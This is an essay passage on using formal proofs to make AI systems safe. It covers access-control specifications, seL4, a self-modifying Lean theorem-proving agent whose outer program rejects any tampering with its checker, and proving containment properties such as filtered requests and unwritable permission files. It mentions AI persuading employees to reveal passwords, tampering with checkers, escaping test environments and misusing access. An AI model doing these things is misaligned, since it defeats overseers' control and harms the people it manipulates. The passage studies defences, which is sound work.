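Tegmark and Omohundro would set such requirements aside at first and begin with problems that are easier to specify, such as computer security, privacy and critical infrastructure. They say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This is a sensible place to start, because people have already produced a formally verified operating-system core, seL4. Tegmark and Omohundro say it took "gargantuan effort", but AI provers should reduce the effort considerably. But the access rule doesn't cover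 an AI that persuades an employee to hand over a password, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to manipulate people.

People don't have to understand the program or the proof, but they do have to understand the specification, the checker, and the model of the machine and its surroundings. This is a small job for a packet filter, but it may be the largest part of the work for an AI system that talks to millions of people and writes its own software.

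### Proof and the approval of new models

None of the self-improving AI agents described so far installs a new version because of a proof that the new version is safe. Proofs have a different role in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that proves mathematical theorems and rewrites its own methods, prompts and tools. A fixed outer program checks every proof in Lean, runs the agent's code in a separate process, and undoes or rejects any attempt to tamper with the checker.

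The agent began with a single attempt at each problem. As it improved, the outer program removed problems that every version could solve and added new ones, and eventually harder ones. After 15 generations, the best version solved 45.1% of a separate set of 244 problems. The first version solved 12.7%, and the best version from a run with a fixed set of problems solved 32.0%.

Lean determines whether each theorem counts as solved, so the agent can't raise its score by reporting false successes. But the system will evaluate any new version that runs and returns output in the right form, and no theorem describes what that version will do. A version could prove every theorem correctly and still misuse any access it had to other systems.

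OpenAI's test environment in July is another case where a laboratory needed assurance about what its agents could do. It relied on monitoring and a record of tests, and Kang and Kim write that there was no proof of "no escape" to check. They recommend designing systems that contain AI agents so that a safety proof exists before deployment, rather than looking for one after the system is built.

A laboratory that wanted to approve a new model by proof today could start with the ordinary software around the model. It could try to prove, for example, that every request from the model passes through a filter, or that the model cannot write to the files that define its own permissions. AI provers are much closer to handling such theorems than theorems about a neural network's behaviour. These proofs would limit what the model could do through the channels in the formal description, however the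 network behaved. They would not establish that the model's advice was honest or that the actions the filter allowed were harmless.
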